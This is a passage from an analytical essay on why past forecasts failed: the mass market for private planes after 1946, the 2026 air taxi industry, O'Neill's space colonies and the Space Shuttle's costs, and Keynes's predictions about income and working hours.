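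Other explanations for the collapse fit later years less well. Parks mentions layoffs in war industries and the cost of college for returning soldiers, and manufacturers had worried about competition from surplus planes. These problems could explain a bad year or two, but if they had been the main cause, sales should have recovered in the prosperous 1950s. Companies delivered only 3,098 new planes for private, business and other non-airline use in 1954. Deliveries rose to 6,778 in 1956, still about a fifth of personal-plane output in 1946.

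People increasingly used private planes for business. Business flying grew seventeenfold, from 250,000 hours in 1941 to 4.3 million in 1955. Flying for pleasure roughly doubled over the same period, to just under 2 million hours, and did not grow between 1951 and 1955. The number of passengers on domestic airlines rose from 6.5 million in 1945 to 38 million in 1955. So the forecasters were right that Americans would take to flying, but most preferred to travel as airline passengers rather than own and fly a plane themselves.

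### Regulation, energy and the difficulty of flying

J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and pilot, argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that outside events, rather than its own shortcomings, held private flying back. He thinks people could have had flying cars by 1950 if the Depression and the war had not intervened. In his account, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, inventors built working flying cars from the 1930s onwards, but first their customers had no money, then the war took over the factories, and finally regulation destroyed most of the private aviation industry.

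Hall also argues more broadly that the usable energy available to civilisation grew by about 7% a year for three centuries, then stopped growing in the 1970s. He blames the halt largely on the regulation of nuclear power, and he thinks most of the failed technological predictions of the 1950s and 1960s had assumed that energy would stay plentiful.

The economist Robin Hanson agrees with this thesis on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He calculates that if the trend had continued, each person would now use about 30 times as much energy, enough for cheap small flying cars. His figure is consistent with fifty years of 7% annual growth, which multiplies a quantity by about 29. But Hall's 7% seems to describe total energy, and because the population has also grown, the increase per person would be smaller. Hanson also blames regulation and legal liability for destroying the market for small planes,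 and thinks cheap nuclear power would have led to far more activity in space.

This explanation fits the 1940s poorly, because sales of private planes collapsed between 1947 and 1949, more than twenty years before energy use flattened and before most of the regulation that Hall complains about. When energy growth stopped in the 1970s, Americans bought more planes. The number of active business aircraft rose from 26,900 in 1970 to 49,391 in 1980, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *General Aviation Profile*.

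Aircraft manufacturers already objected to regulation in the 1940s. According to the American Historical Association, they told the government that airworthiness rules had raised prices far more than safety required. They also wanted a pilot's certificate to be as easy to get as a driving licence. At the time, the rules required at least 10 hours of instruction and 30 hours of solo flying.

The rules can't explain much of the collapse, though these complaints about them may have been fair. The authorities approved 19 models of light plane between October 1945 and the end of 1946, and companies had increased production seventeenfold under the same system. At the start of 1947 more than 400,000 Americans already had pilot's licences, about five times the number of civil aircraft in the country. The training rules no longer stood in their way, yet most of them did not buy a plane.

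Cheaper planes would not have changed the total cost much either. If deregulation had halved the price of the pamphlet's plane from $2,000 to $1,000, the total cost over seven years would have fallen by 11%, from $9,000 to $8,000, because most of the money went on flying and maintaining the plane. Looser rules might have reduced some of those running costs too, but a plane would still have been useless for taking children to school.

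Hall's explanation fits the period after 1980 better. By 1994 the number of business aircraft had fallen to 26,500, slightly below its 1970 level. Congress limited manufacturers' liability for older planes that year, and by 1998 the number had partly recovered, to 32,611. We would expect a recovery if lawsuits had been holding the industry back, but the economy was also booming, and the government changed its counting methods in 1995.

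A defender of Hall could also say that the planes of 1946 were only a first attempt. Early cars were also unreliable and not very useful, but manufacturers improved them because people were free to experiment. On this view, regulation prevented the second and third attempts that might have produced a plane ordinary families could use, even though it didn't cause the collapse. Sales figures from the 1940s cannot refute this, because they cover only the first attempt.

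The evidence for it is mostly stories about inventors. Molt Taylor waited seven years after the first flight of his Aerocar, a plane that could also drive on roads, for a certificate of airworthiness. He was still negotiating with Ford about mass production in 1975, when, by his account, federal agencies turned the idea down "because everybody would have one" and the agencies couldn't handle the traffic. If he was right about their reasons, the officials believed a forecast much like Parlin's. But this is one disappointed inventor's account, and Ford never tested whether everybody would buy one.

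Seliger's review *Where Is My Flying Car?*, which shares its title with Hall's book, gives a simpler answer. Flying is difficult, uses a lot of energy and is catastrophic when it goes wrong, and many people already drive badly in two dimensions. A neighbourhood full of private helicopters would also be extremely loud. These difficulties were much the same in 1946 as in 1949, so they don't explain why sales fell when they did, though they help to explain why sales stayed so low once the enthusiasts had bought their planes.

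Private planes were also inconvenient, even when they were easy to fly. The Ercoupe, a light plane designed by Fred Weick, had no rudder pedals and was almost impossible to stall. Students commonly flew it alone after three or four hours. A passenger with no training once found herself alone in one in the air, and landed it with little more damage than a bent propeller and a bitten lip. Macy's displayed the Ercoupe in New York, and the Marshall Field department store in Chicago sold 40 in a month. It still didn't become an everyday vehicle. Its owners had few convenient places to land and no transport when they got there.

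That last problem might have been solvable. Enthusiasts proposed landing strips beside highways, so that no pilot would be more than about 15 miles from one, and the manufacturer William T. Piper thought that private aviation depended on communities building cheap airfields. The CAA opposed the roadside strips. More strips might have led more people to buy planes, but drivers already had a road to almost everywhere they wanted to go.

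### Air taxis in 2026

Much of the money for personal flight now goes into electric aircraft that take off and land vertically (eVTOLs). Most companies intend to run them as air taxis, so passengers would not have to own, store or pilot an aircraft.

By 1 December 2026, no electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft (eVTOL) had received type certification from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the design approval required for routine commercial service. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reported that nobody had bought a ticket for an American air taxi that year. Electric aircraft had flown real routes under a government pilot programme, carrying medicines, disaster supplies and a pig heart for transplant research, but the plane that carried the heart used a runway.

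Some reports make air taxis sound further along than this. Planetizen's *Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026) appeared in November, after two companies had received certificates that let them carry passengers while testing the market. But one of them, Archer, could use its certificate only for piloted demonstrations from a runway, according to *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026). Its aircraft had not yet switched from vertical to forward flight with a pilot aboard, and the company's chief executive planned to be the first passenger in 2027.

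China is ahead on certification. EHang has all four main approvals for its pilotless two-seater, the EH216-S, covering design, production, airworthiness and operation. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (Yan, 2026) reported that it had completed more than 5,000 passenger flights in Hefei by September. But it still couldn't sell tickets to the public. *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (Wu, 2026) reported that regulators had delayed commercial approval after a piloted light aircraft of a different kind crashed in June. EHang withdrew its revenue forecast of 600 million yuan for the year.

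Its founder, Hu Huazhi, said that demand was not the problem. He may be right, and passengers on the trial flights rated the experience 4.94 out of 5 on average. But people who enjoy a novel flight over a park would not necessarily pay to commute that way. Like the 1946 magazine survey, their ratings are weaker evidence of demand than sales would be.

Literal flying cars have made less commercial progress. Slovakia certified one, the AirCar, in 2022, but the United States had certified the Aerocar more than sixty years earlier, so certification alone is poor evidence that a mass market will follow. Several eVTOL makers have failed. Kitty Hawk, backed by Google co-founder Larry Page, closed in 2022, and the German companies Lilium and Volocopter filed for insolvency in late 2024.

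Forecasts for air taxis have had a poor record since at least the 1950s. In 1952 the Port of New York Authority predicted that 5 million helicopter passengers a year would be entering or leaving Manhattan by 1970. One of its officials said helicopter travel would become as common as air travel was in 1957. Helicopter services never came close to this. More recently, Uber's air taxi division expected to launch in 2023. Joby bought the division in 2021 and aimed for 2024, and manufacturers later moved their targets to 2025 and 2026. Joby and Archer now expect to carry their first American passengers in 2027.

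The expected wait for air taxis has shortened despite the delays. In 2021 Joby's target was about three years away, and in late 2026 it was about one year away, because the target had moved by three years while more than five years passed. But the new date is only for the first passengers, so even if the companies meet it, that would not show how many people will fly regularly, which is what the forecasters of 1930, 1945 and 1952 got wrong.

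### Wrong or early?

A forecast that gives a date is wrong if the event hasn't happened by then. People who say the forecast was early rather than wrong are making a second forecast, that the event will still happen, and they need evidence for that too.

The 1964 RAND panel expected automatic translation too soon, but people did eventually use it every day, so it makes sense to call that forecast early. The forecasts for private planes had still not come true by 1996, 41 years after the CAA's target date. Bourque put the number of light planes registered in the United States that year at about 200,000, which was half of what the CAA had predicted and a fifth of Parlin's million. The population had grown by about 60% since 1955, so planes per person had increased by only about a third.

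The Depression, the war and the surplus planes were temporary obstacles, but the predicted market did not appear after they passed. The more lasting obstacle was that other ways to travel were usually cheaper or more convenient, and they kept improving too. A private plane in 1956 had to compete with airlines and highways that were better than those Parlin saw in 1930. On this evidence, the forecasts of a plane for every prosperous family were wrong rather than just premature.

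Successful air taxis would not make Parlin's and the CAA's predictions right. Both predicted the number of planes, most of which they expected families and businesses to own, and air taxi passengers don't own the aircraft. It is fairer to compare air taxis with the Port Authority's forecast of helicopter passengers. That forecast could still turn out to have been early, since electric aircraft may be quieter and cheaper to run than the helicopters of the 1950s.

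Selling tickets to the public would test whether air taxis are viable and whether regulation is holding them back, as Hall believes. The useful figures would be the fares needed to cover a company's full costs and the number of passengers who return after the novelty wears off. If regulators in several countries allow sales and most seats are still empty after ten years, it will be hard to keep blaming regulation. If regular passengers fill the aircraft at fares that cover the costs, Hall will have much stronger evidence than he has from the 1940s.

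## Why were the space colonies forecast in the 1970s never built?

Nobody built the space colonies that Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton University, forecast in the 1970s. The immediate reason is that no government would pay for them. O'Neill expected the colonies to repay their cost by selling electricity to Earth, but he relied on forecasts for the Space Shuttle that were wrong by a factor of more than 25, and he underestimated how much cheaper other sources of energy could become. We can see which of his assumptions failed because he did far more arithmetic than most people who forecast space settlement.

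### O'Neill's plan

The idea began in 1969 as an exercise for ambitious students in an introductory physics course. O'Neill asked whether a planet's surface was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation, and his calculations persuaded him that it wasn't. O'Neill (1974) argued in *The Colonization of Space* that people could build comfortable, self-sufficient colonies within two decades with existing materials.

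Lifting material off Earth is expensive, so Gerard O'Neill planned to get 98% of the first colony's mass from the Moon, where sending a kilogram into open space takes about a twentieth as much energy as it does from Earth. Rockets using the Shuttle's engines would carry 2,000 workers and about 10,000 tons of equipment and supplies to L5, a point on the Moon's orbit where objects can keep a stable position relative to the Earth and the Moon. About 200 more people would set up a mine on the Moon.

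The miners would send lunar soil to L5 with a mass driver, an electric motor laid out in a straight line several miles long. It would accelerate small buckets of soil to 1.5 miles a second, fast enough to escape the Moon's gravity. Each bucket would release its load and return for another. O'Neill estimated that one machine running a quarter of the time could launch half a million tons in six years.

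At L5, workers would use concentrated sunlight to turn the soil into metal, glass and oxygen. They would build Island One, a rotating habitat for 10,000 people, with normal gravity, farms and streams. About 4,000 of its residents would then build more colonies, and the other 6,000 would make two solar power stations a year. Each station would move to an orbit that kept it above the same place on Earth, and beam power down as microwaves.

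In his testimony to Congress, *Space Colonization and Energy Supply to Earth*, O'Neill (1975) put the cost of Island One at $100 billion, give or take $50 billion, or roughly two and a half times the cost of the Apollo programme. Each colony would be able to build a copy of itself in two years, and construction would stop after the sixteenth because the electricity market would be full. O'Neill (1976), in *Space Colonies*, calculated that selling power at 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and later at 1 cent, would repay the whole investment with 10% interest in 24 years.

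Electricity was a later addition to the business case for space colonies. In 1974 O'Neill suggested that colonies might export crystals and titanium products. *A Survey of SPS* (1976), a review of solar power satellites by the consultancy PRC, lists power stations among the things that he and others had since added. Handmer's critique *The High Frontier* (2018), which shares its title with O'Neill's 1976 book, describes the space city without electricity exports as "a solution looking for a problem".

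In 1974 O'Neill gave 1988 as the earliest date for a colony of 10,000 people and 2008 for one that might hold up to 20 million. In 1976 he thought the first colony could be in place before 1990 if work began at once. In his 1981 book, *2081*, he expected many colonies by about 2010. Around 1990, when the first colony should have been finished, his *Alternative Plan for U.S. National Space Program* still allowed ten years for the first pilot plants. The blogger Dan Luu, who gave Kurzweil and Kaku low scores, did not give O'Neill a percentage score because most of his predictions were about dates too far ahead to judge, but thought O'Neill had done very badly on the rest.

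### What the Shuttle would cost

O'Neill based his launch costs on estimates from people who knew the Shuttle's design. At a meeting in 1974, specialists from NASA and Princeton estimated that shipping freight to L5 would cost $190 to $400 a pound, and he used $425. He had reason to think this was cautious. The researcher Carl Shulman reports on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, that the specialists O'Neill consulted for his book told him his critical numbers were too conservative. But they shared their expectations of the Shuttle, much as RAND's space experts had shared an official timetable, so their agreement was little further evidence that the numbers were right.

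NASA's head, James Fletcher, told Congress in 1972 that a Shuttle flight would cost $10.5 million, according to Aerospace Notes' *NASA's Space Shuttle* (2016). O'Neill's book used a figure of $10 million, according to Knowledge (XXG), an online copy of his Wikipedia biography. Some engineers were far more hopeful than Fletcher. *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history of the programme, describes a 1970 speech in which Max Hunter of Lockheed proposed 95 flights a year at about $350,000 each, or $7 a pound.

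These low prices depended on frequent flights, because a launch site and its staff cost nearly as much in a quiet year as in a busy one. In *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, Heiss and Morgenstern (1972) made NASA's case for the Shuttle using a forecast of 514 flights between 1979 and 1990, about 43 a year, down from 736 flights in an earlier version. They calculated that America's launches in the late 1960s had been equivalent to 61 Shuttle flights a year, so they assumed the country would stay almost as active in space as during the race to the Moon.

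The number of flights largely determined whether the Shuttle was worth building. In the earlier version, with a 10% discount rate, it would have taken about 850 flights to justify spending $20 billion on development, and about 500 to justify $12.8 billion, the expected cost of the design NASA was considering. NASA then chose a cheaper design. People planning colonies used similar forecasts. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, a study from the mid-1970s, took its figure of 582 flights by five orbiters from NASA's plans.

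| | Forecast in the early 1970s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle flights, 1979–1990 | 514 | 38 |
| Flights a year | 48 | Between 4 and 5 on average, never more than 9 |
| Cost per flight, in 2010 dollars | About $44 million | About $1.2 billion |

The forecast of 48 flights a year comes from Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011). The outcomes come from Pielke's *Space Shuttle Costs* (2011), except that the flight total includes the second flight of 1981, which his list omits. Prices rose about 4.2-fold between 1972 and 2010 on Pielke's index, so Fletcher's $10.5 million equals $44 million in 2010 dollars. The actual cost was about 27 times that, not counting what NASA spent on development before the Shuttle entered service.

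Infrequent flights explain much, but not all, of the gap between the Shuttle's predicted and actual cost per flight. From 1991 to 2010 the programme cost about $4.7 billion a year and averaged 4.7 flights a year, so each flight cost about $1 billion. Even if NASA could have flown 48 times a year for the same money, which is very unlikely, each flight would have cost about $98 million, more than double the figure Fletcher had given Congress.

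The Shuttle took much longer to prepare for each flight than its planners had expected. A shortage of customers doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Resources' *Space transportation policy a year of upheaval* reports that in the three years before 1986, subsidies covered 50% to 75% of the true cost of a Shuttle flight, and that the makers of conventional rockets had almost closed their assembly lines because they couldn't match the price.

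A guest columnist in *SSI Update* (1988), the newsletter of O'Neill's Space Studies Institute, blamed the Nixon administration for halving the Shuttle's development budget. NASA gave up a reusable first stage that could fly back to the launch site, which saved money on development but made every flight more expensive. The columnist put the cost of reaching low orbit at $2,800 to $6,000 a pound, depending on the accounting.

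These prices made Island One far too expensive. The Space Review's *Revisiting Island One* recalculates O'Neill's budget with a launch price of $10,000 a pound, almost 25 times what he had assumed, and gets a total of $1.5 trillion to $10 trillion. His middle estimate also required 3,000 flights of a heavy cargo rocket in six years, which he thought 10 to 20 vehicles could manage. If each flew only three times a year, the job would take 150 to 200 vehicles. Even that rate is optimistic, since NASA's whole Shuttle fleet averaged fewer than five flights a year.

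O'Neill's group later cut the requirement to about 250 Shuttle flights, which Handmer says people at the time expected to take about five years. The Shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years.

### A few thousand people in place of an industry

Even with cheap launches, the colonists would have had to be highly productive. O'Neill assumed that each would produce 13 to 25 tons a year, about as much as a worker in heavy industry on Earth. At that rate, the 6,000 people building power stations would produce 78,000 to 150,000 tons of finished equipment a year.

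A steelworker on Earth achieves such figures with the help of people at other companies, who dig the ore, make the furnace linings, repair the cranes and supply thousands of spare parts. O'Neill planned to import light, complicated things such as computers, but the colonists would have to do most of the heavy work themselves. Shulman doubts that several thousand people could replace the supply chains for mining, solar power and habitat construction without at least halving their productivity. Halving it would cancel most of the advantage that O'Neill expected from working in space.

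Handmer doubts that fewer than 10,000 people could run a nearly self-sufficient city that processes metal, and he estimates that full self-sufficiency on Mars would take a million. He points out that almost any country would find such a compact industrial system extremely valuable. Isolated countries have tried dozens of times to make everything they need, and none has succeeded, even though they had far more than 10,000 workers and did not have to make their own air.

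### What people would want

O'Neill's forecast also depended on three beliefs about demand: that people would want to escape a crowded planet, that they would need ever more electricity, and that many would enjoy living in orbit.

In 1974, when O'Neill wrote, the world's population was doubling every 35 years. He worked through a worst case in which growth never slowed, and found that emigration to space could start to reduce the number of people on Earth by about 2050, after a peak of 16.5 billion. He called this an example, not a prediction. Growth did slow, but even if it hadn't, people short of room would have had cheaper places to go. Shulman notes that farming poor land on Earth costs less than building greenhouses, which cost less than farms in space. Deserts also have air and are much easier to reach than L5.

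Energy use had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it every ten years. This mattered to O'Neill because he planned to sell to utilities that needed new power stations. A country with 100 power stations needs seven more the next year if demand grows by 7%, but only one more if it grows by 1%, not counting replacements. On his fastest schedule, the colonies would supply all new American generating capacity by 1995. But growth in demand slowed soon after his book came out, and when energy prices fell in the early 1980s, research on space solar power lost its funding.

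The attraction of living in orbit is harder to assess. In *Gerard K. O'Neill on Space Colonies*, a 1979 interview with Davis, O'Neill said that Island One would feel like an Italian hill town, with a climate like that of Carmel, California, and a government as intimate as a New England town meeting. Residents could fly under their own power near the axis, where they would weigh almost nothing. He recognised that the colony would be productive only if talented, hard-working people chose to live there.

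His evidence that they would came mostly from letters he received. He reported that more than 99% were favourable and that many of the writers saw themselves as future colonists. Volunteers in Tucson, Arizona, spent a week publicising the project, then telephoned a random sample of residents two weeks later. Of those they reached, 45% had heard of it, and two-thirds of that group were in favour, or about 30% of the city. Like the families who told a magazine in 1946 that they were considering buying a plane, these people could approve without giving anything up. The letters were even weaker evidence, because people who dislike an idea seldom write to its inventor.

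The Space Review's *The god that failed* argues that the movement collapsed because people didn't like what it offered. The article discusses Isaac Asimov's 1976 story for *National Geographic*, in which a reporter visits a colony of 10,000 people in 2026. The reporter tries a rabbit-meat hot dog and a goat-milk shake and learns about the farms and factories, but finds little that would make an ordinary American want to leave home. At the start of December 2026, the two real space stations housed ten people.

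That argument may be right, but the movement's failure is weak evidence for it. Nobody had the chance to buy or refuse a home in orbit, and 10,000 colonists would have been a tiny fraction of the population. The plan depended more on what people staying on Earth wanted. Taxpayers would have had to prefer a colony to everything else $100 billion could buy, and electricity customers mostly wanted cheap power and didn't care whether it came from space.

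### Twice the sunlight

Shulman tests whether the electricity could have been cheap. At Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre of space receives about 1.36 kilowatts of sunlight all the time. A good desert site receives a little over 0.3 kilowatts on average, once night, weather and the seasons are taken into account. The advantage of space is therefore

1.36 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 4.5,

which Shulman rounds to four. O'Neill's own figures imply that turning the power into microwaves and back would lose about half of it, so the advantage on the ground is only about twofold. Radiation damage, transmitters, receivers and the cost of working in space would reduce it further. Shulman concludes that the profit might have been small or negative even if transport had cost almost nothing.

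An example with invented figures for a solar panel shows how little extra cost a twofold gain can justify. Suppose a square metre of panel costs $100 and weighs one kilogram. In space it generates as much electricity as about 2.3 square metres in the desert, so it saves the owner $130. All the extra costs of putting it in space must total no more than that. The Space Review gives $22,000 a kilogram as a realistic price for reaching low orbit, so the launch alone would cost about 170 times the saving.

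O'Neill wanted to build power stations from lunar material because he knew that launching whole ones from Earth made little economic sense. But his plan still required launching the mine, the factories and the workers. Shulman converts O'Neill's 1975 estimates for the first facility into $142 billion to $834 billion in today's money, and calculates that the Shuttle's actual costs would have raised the total into the trillions. Handmer estimates that in 2018 a day of a person's time cost about 10,000 times as much in space as on Earth. A colony of 10,000 people would surely have lowered that ratio, but it would have needed a ratio of about three to compete.

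Meanwhile, solar power on Earth kept getting cheaper. According to Shulman, the solar capacity a dollar buys has doubled every five to seven years. One doubling, which takes about as long as O'Neill allowed for building Island One, would match the advantage of space. Over the 24 years he needed to repay the investment, the same rate would multiply the capacity per dollar by 11 to 28. Cheaper cells would have helped his stations too, but they also make a twofold gain worth less. If the price of the panel in the example falls to $10, putting it in space saves $13 instead of $130, while the launch cost stays the same.

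O'Neill predicted that the colonies would sell power for 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour at first and 1 cent later, or about 5 cents and 3.4 cents in 2010 dollars. By 2018 the lowest wholesale price for solar power was 2.3 cents, according to Handmer. So even if the colonies had delivered power as O'Neill predicted, the best solar farms on Earth would eventually have undercut them.

This comparison is slightly unfair to O'Neill. On his fastest schedule, the colonies would have repaid their costs by the early 2000s, before solar power on Earth became so cheap. Falling prices for conventional fuels hurt the idea first, in the 1980s. Shulman's calculation also leaves out the cost of storing solar power for use at night, which was a serious obstacle in the 1970s. That obstacle would have justified delaying solar farms on Earth, but not building in space, since the US government spent about $29 billion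 on research into all forms of renewable energy from 1948 to 2018, less than O'Neill's lowest estimate for Island One, which was $33 billion in 1975 money.

O'Neill asked whether space could supply energy more cheaply than the sources of 1975. To sell for decades, energy from space also had to stay cheaper than every other source that people might improve in the meantime. Private planes faced the same problem as airlines and highways improved. A forecaster can be right that a need exists and that a new technology could meet it, but still be wrong because an older or simpler technology meets it first.

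### O'Neill's defence

O'Neill usually wrote in conditionals. He said people could build colonies "if we so choose", and the first could be ready before 1990 "if we were to start now, with determination and drive". Nobody started, so the lack of a colony by 1990 doesn't show that those statements were false. His book went a little further, saying that establishing a space community was unlikely to take more than 30 years, though he added that this wasn't a prediction. Those 30 years ended in about 2006 without a space community.

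Gerard O'Neill's supporters say that his plan was never tried. The government gave the research about $40,000 in 1975, although he wanted between $500,000 and $1 million a year. A reviewer at Fourmilab argues that nobody found a technical flaw or a fatal economic problem, and that society abandoned the idea. National Space Society's *Book Review* quotes Roger O'Neill's similar view that humanity had chosen not to develop the technology. But it also quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, an early supporter, who wrote that the dream makes sense "if, and only if" launch costs fall drastically.

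The defence is stronger for some parts of the plan than for others. O'Neill's mass driver existed only on paper in 1976, but engineers built one in 1983 with coils as wide as a lunar launcher would need, and its performance was within 1% of the design. Nobody has built a large rotating habitat, so that part remains untested. NASA tested the assumption about launch costs by flying the Shuttle for thirty years.

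O'Neill called the decision to replace expendable rockets with the Shuttle a "disastrous mistake", and he responded to the Shuttle's failure by changing his plan. In a 1988 appendix quoted in a Slashdot review, he complained that the United States had "thrown away" a fifteen-year lead in space. He now relied on machines operated from Earth that could make most of their own heavy parts. His plan from around 1990 starts with less than 50 tons of equipment and doubles it seven times, to 128 times the original amount. The enlarged system would process about 100,000 tons of lunar material a year.

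The new plan needed far fewer launches, but it also weakened the case for a settlement. In the 1976 plan, thousands of people had to live at L5 to do the work. If remotely controlled machines could do most of it, the power stations might become cheaper, but there would be much less reason to house 10,000 people nearby. O'Neill still expected habitats for construction workers and their families. But he had told Davis in 1979 that nobody would build colonies that didn't make a profit, and a company trying to make a profit would send as few people as it could.

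### What a careful reader could have noticed in 1976

Some of O'Neill's mistakes were hard to avoid. Few people knew when the growth in energy use would slow, and the Shuttle's shortfall was difficult to predict even for people who had watched it fly. After eight years of flights, Pielke and a colleague predicted that it would fly eight times a year from 1991 to 2010, but it averaged 4.7.

Even without knowing what the Shuttle would cost, a reader in 1976 could have recalculated the budget using the price of Apollo's rockets, which had cost thousands of dollars for each kilogram they put into orbit. This would have shown that the plan worked only if the Shuttle, which had never flown, was as cheap as its builders hoped.

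The sunlight figure was easier to check. O'Neill wrote in 1976 that a square metre in space receives ten times as much solar energy in a year as one in the sunniest parts of Arizona or New Mexico, and that a power plant in space could therefore run at a tenth of the cost. The true ratio is between four and five. Any physicist with weather records could have corrected the figure, which would have removed more than half of the claimed advantage even before accounting for transmission losses.

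O'Neill's own testimony also showed how easily the projected profits could disappear. He calculated that benefits would be 2.7 times costs with interest at 10%, but only about equal to costs at 13%, and he warned that stretching out the programme would be disastrous. *Space Settlements*, the report of a NASA design study, gave a ratio of only 1.02 at 10%, so a cost overrun of just over 2% would have wiped out the gain. Estimates of the first colony's cost then ranged from $33 billion to $200 billion.

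Prominent scientists endorsed the plan, but mostly as engineering. The astronomer Carl Sagan told Congress that the engineering seemed to be "perfectly well worked out" but that the plan would be extremely expensive. Funding was the least likely of O'Neill's conditions to be met. He accepted that private investors would stay away until the risks were almost zero, so the government would have to invest first. Yet he told Congress in 1975 that NASA was under standing orders to plan for constant or falling budgets, and that national pride and a sense of adventure had motivated the Moon landings. Someone who believed all of his engineering could still have doubted that the government would soon spend two and a half times the cost of Apollo on a new way to generate electricity.

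## Does growing wealth tell us what people will buy?

American taxpayers would not pay for O'Neill's colonies in the 1970s, but their descendants may be several times richer. Those descendants may still not buy what earlier forecasters wanted and couldn't afford. The best-known test of whether wealth predicts spending is the economist John Maynard Keynes's essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which forecast incomes a century ahead fairly accurately but misjudged what people would do with the money.

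### Keynes's two forecasts

Keynes predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high after a hundred years, and suggested that mankind would then have solved its economic problem or be close to it. He assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. He reasoned mostly from compound growth. Capital growing at 2% a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was improving by more than 1% a year.

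Keynes's second forecast was about work. He divided needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative ones, which we feel only if satisfying them lifts us above other people. This report calls the relative ones wants. Keynes thought they might be insatiable, because the standard rises as everyone gets richer. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs, perhaps quite soon, and then turn to other things. He thought most would still need a little work to be contented, so he proposed sharing out what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He was vague about when this would happen. He also wrote in the essay that people must go on honouring avarice for at least another hundred years, so a defender could place the fifteen-hour week some time after 2030.

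Keynes's income forecast has done well. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts British output per person in 2011 at 5.15 times its 1931 level, or growth of about 2.1% a year. British income in 2030 would have to be 22% lower than in 2011 to miss the bottom of Keynes's range. Incomes grew even though both of his conditions failed, since there was another world war and the world's population roughly quadrupled.

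Working hours have not fallen nearly as far as forecast. British men worked an average of 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, whereas a fifteen-hour week comes to 780. Olson (2026), in *The countries that work the most hours produce the least per hour*, finds that even workers in Germany, Denmark and Norway, who have some of the shortest hours, work about 1,330 to 1,400 hours a year, or 26 or 27 hours a week averaged over the whole year.

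Britain could have afforded much shorter hours. If output had fallen in proportion, men working 780 hours in 2011 would still have had about

5.15 × 780 ÷ 1,840 ≈ 2.2

times the income of 1931. This is a crude calculation, partly because many more women had paid jobs by 2011, but it shows that capability wasn't the obstacle. British people spent most of the gain instead, and their consumption per person rose 4.7-fold.

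### Why people kept working

Men gained some of the missing leisure in old age. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old man could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011, mainly because men were living longer. Paid work fell from 38.5% of his expected waking hours to 22.8%. His expected lifetime hours outside paid work rose by 58%, slightly more than the 53% Crafts calculates for a fifteen-hour week and the life expectancy that experts predicted in the 1930s. But some of those hours went on housework, and leisure alone rose by about 42%. A long retirement is also expensive, which gave men a reason to keep working until they reached it.

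Average hours may not have fallen overall among people of prime working age. Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, used labour surveys from 160 countries and found no evidence that people aged 20 to 59 work less as their countries grow richer. Americans of that age, including those without jobs, averaged about 30 hours a week in 1900 and average about the same today. Men's hours fell while women's paid hours rose. Gethin and Saez call the belief that wealth and technology will shorten work "entirely wrong", whether it comes from Keynes or from AI enthusiasts today.

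They attribute the differences between countries mostly to schooling, pensions, labour law and social norms. If they are right, working hours are weaker evidence of what people want than purchases are. Someone who works forty hours a week may never have had the choice of working fifteen at the same hourly pay, because few employers offer it.

Economists have proposed several other explanations, many of them in Pecchi and Piga's collection *Revisiting Keynes* (2008). One is that people kept working to buy things that hardly anyone had in 1930, such as televisions and foreign holidays. This is surely part of the answer, but new goods can also make free time more attractive. Crafts cites the economic historian Dora Costa, who thinks cheaper and more varied recreation made people enjoy retirement more.

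Another explanation is status. If people work to keep ahead of their neighbours, quadrupling everyone's income doesn't weaken that motive, and anyone who cuts their hours alone falls behind. That would fit Gethin and Saez's evidence that regulation matters, since a law can shorten everybody's hours at once. The status explanation is hard to test, though, because such a law would also shorten the hours of people who don't care about keeping ahead of their neighbours.

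Inequality could matter too, because average income can rise while many workers gain little. *The Elusive Leisure Society* (Veal, 2009) cites research showing that real wages and salaries in the United States were flat from 1973 to 1990. But if low pay were the main reason for long hours, the best-paid workers should have cut their hours the most. In the time diaries that Crafts uses, paid work by highly educated British men rose from 320 minutes a day in 1974 to 332 in 2014, while paid work by less educated men fell from 356 to 318.

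A higher wage lets people afford more time off, but it also makes each hour off cost more in lost pay. The second effect may have been stronger for educated men, or they may have liked their jobs. Keynes expected most people to need some work to be content. Crafts reports some evidence against this. British people's satisfaction with life averaged about 7.8 out of 10 at ages 65 and 70, higher than at any age between 20 and 65. This evidence is not conclusive, because those who loved their work may have been less likely to retire.

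The evidence is strongest for longer retirement and for the effect of laws and pensions. New goods and status probably matter too, but nobody seems to have a good measure of how much. These explanations could all be true even if Keynes's income forecast was right.

### Leisure in the year 2000

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made a similar forecast in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. As Veal recounts, they estimated that the average American with a more or less full-time job worked 2,000 hours a year, and that the postwar trend would cut this to between 1,700 and 1,900 by 2000 if it continued. But they thought people would probably start to take more of their rising productivity as leisure, so they could imagine hours falling well below 1,500, possibly below 1,000. In their scenario for a leisure-oriented society, people worked 1,100 hours a year, with 147 working days and 218 days off.

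Americans, including part-time workers, averaged 1,880 hours of work in 2000, according to *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026) from the Japanese labour research institute JILPT. The simple trend was about right, and Kahn and Wiener's adjustment made their forecast worse. Veal notes that they gave no basis for the adjustment, even though they had observed that very little of the postwar gain in productivity had gone into leisure.

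Veal suggests that slower growth may explain why the forecast was wrong. Kahn and Wiener seem to have assumed that productivity would rise by 3% a year, enough to raise incomes by 150% by 2000 if hours stayed the same. Productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, and productivity actually rose by about 85%. Slower growth can only be part of the explanation, because workers who produced 85% more per hour could still have taken much more time off.

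### How growth errors compound

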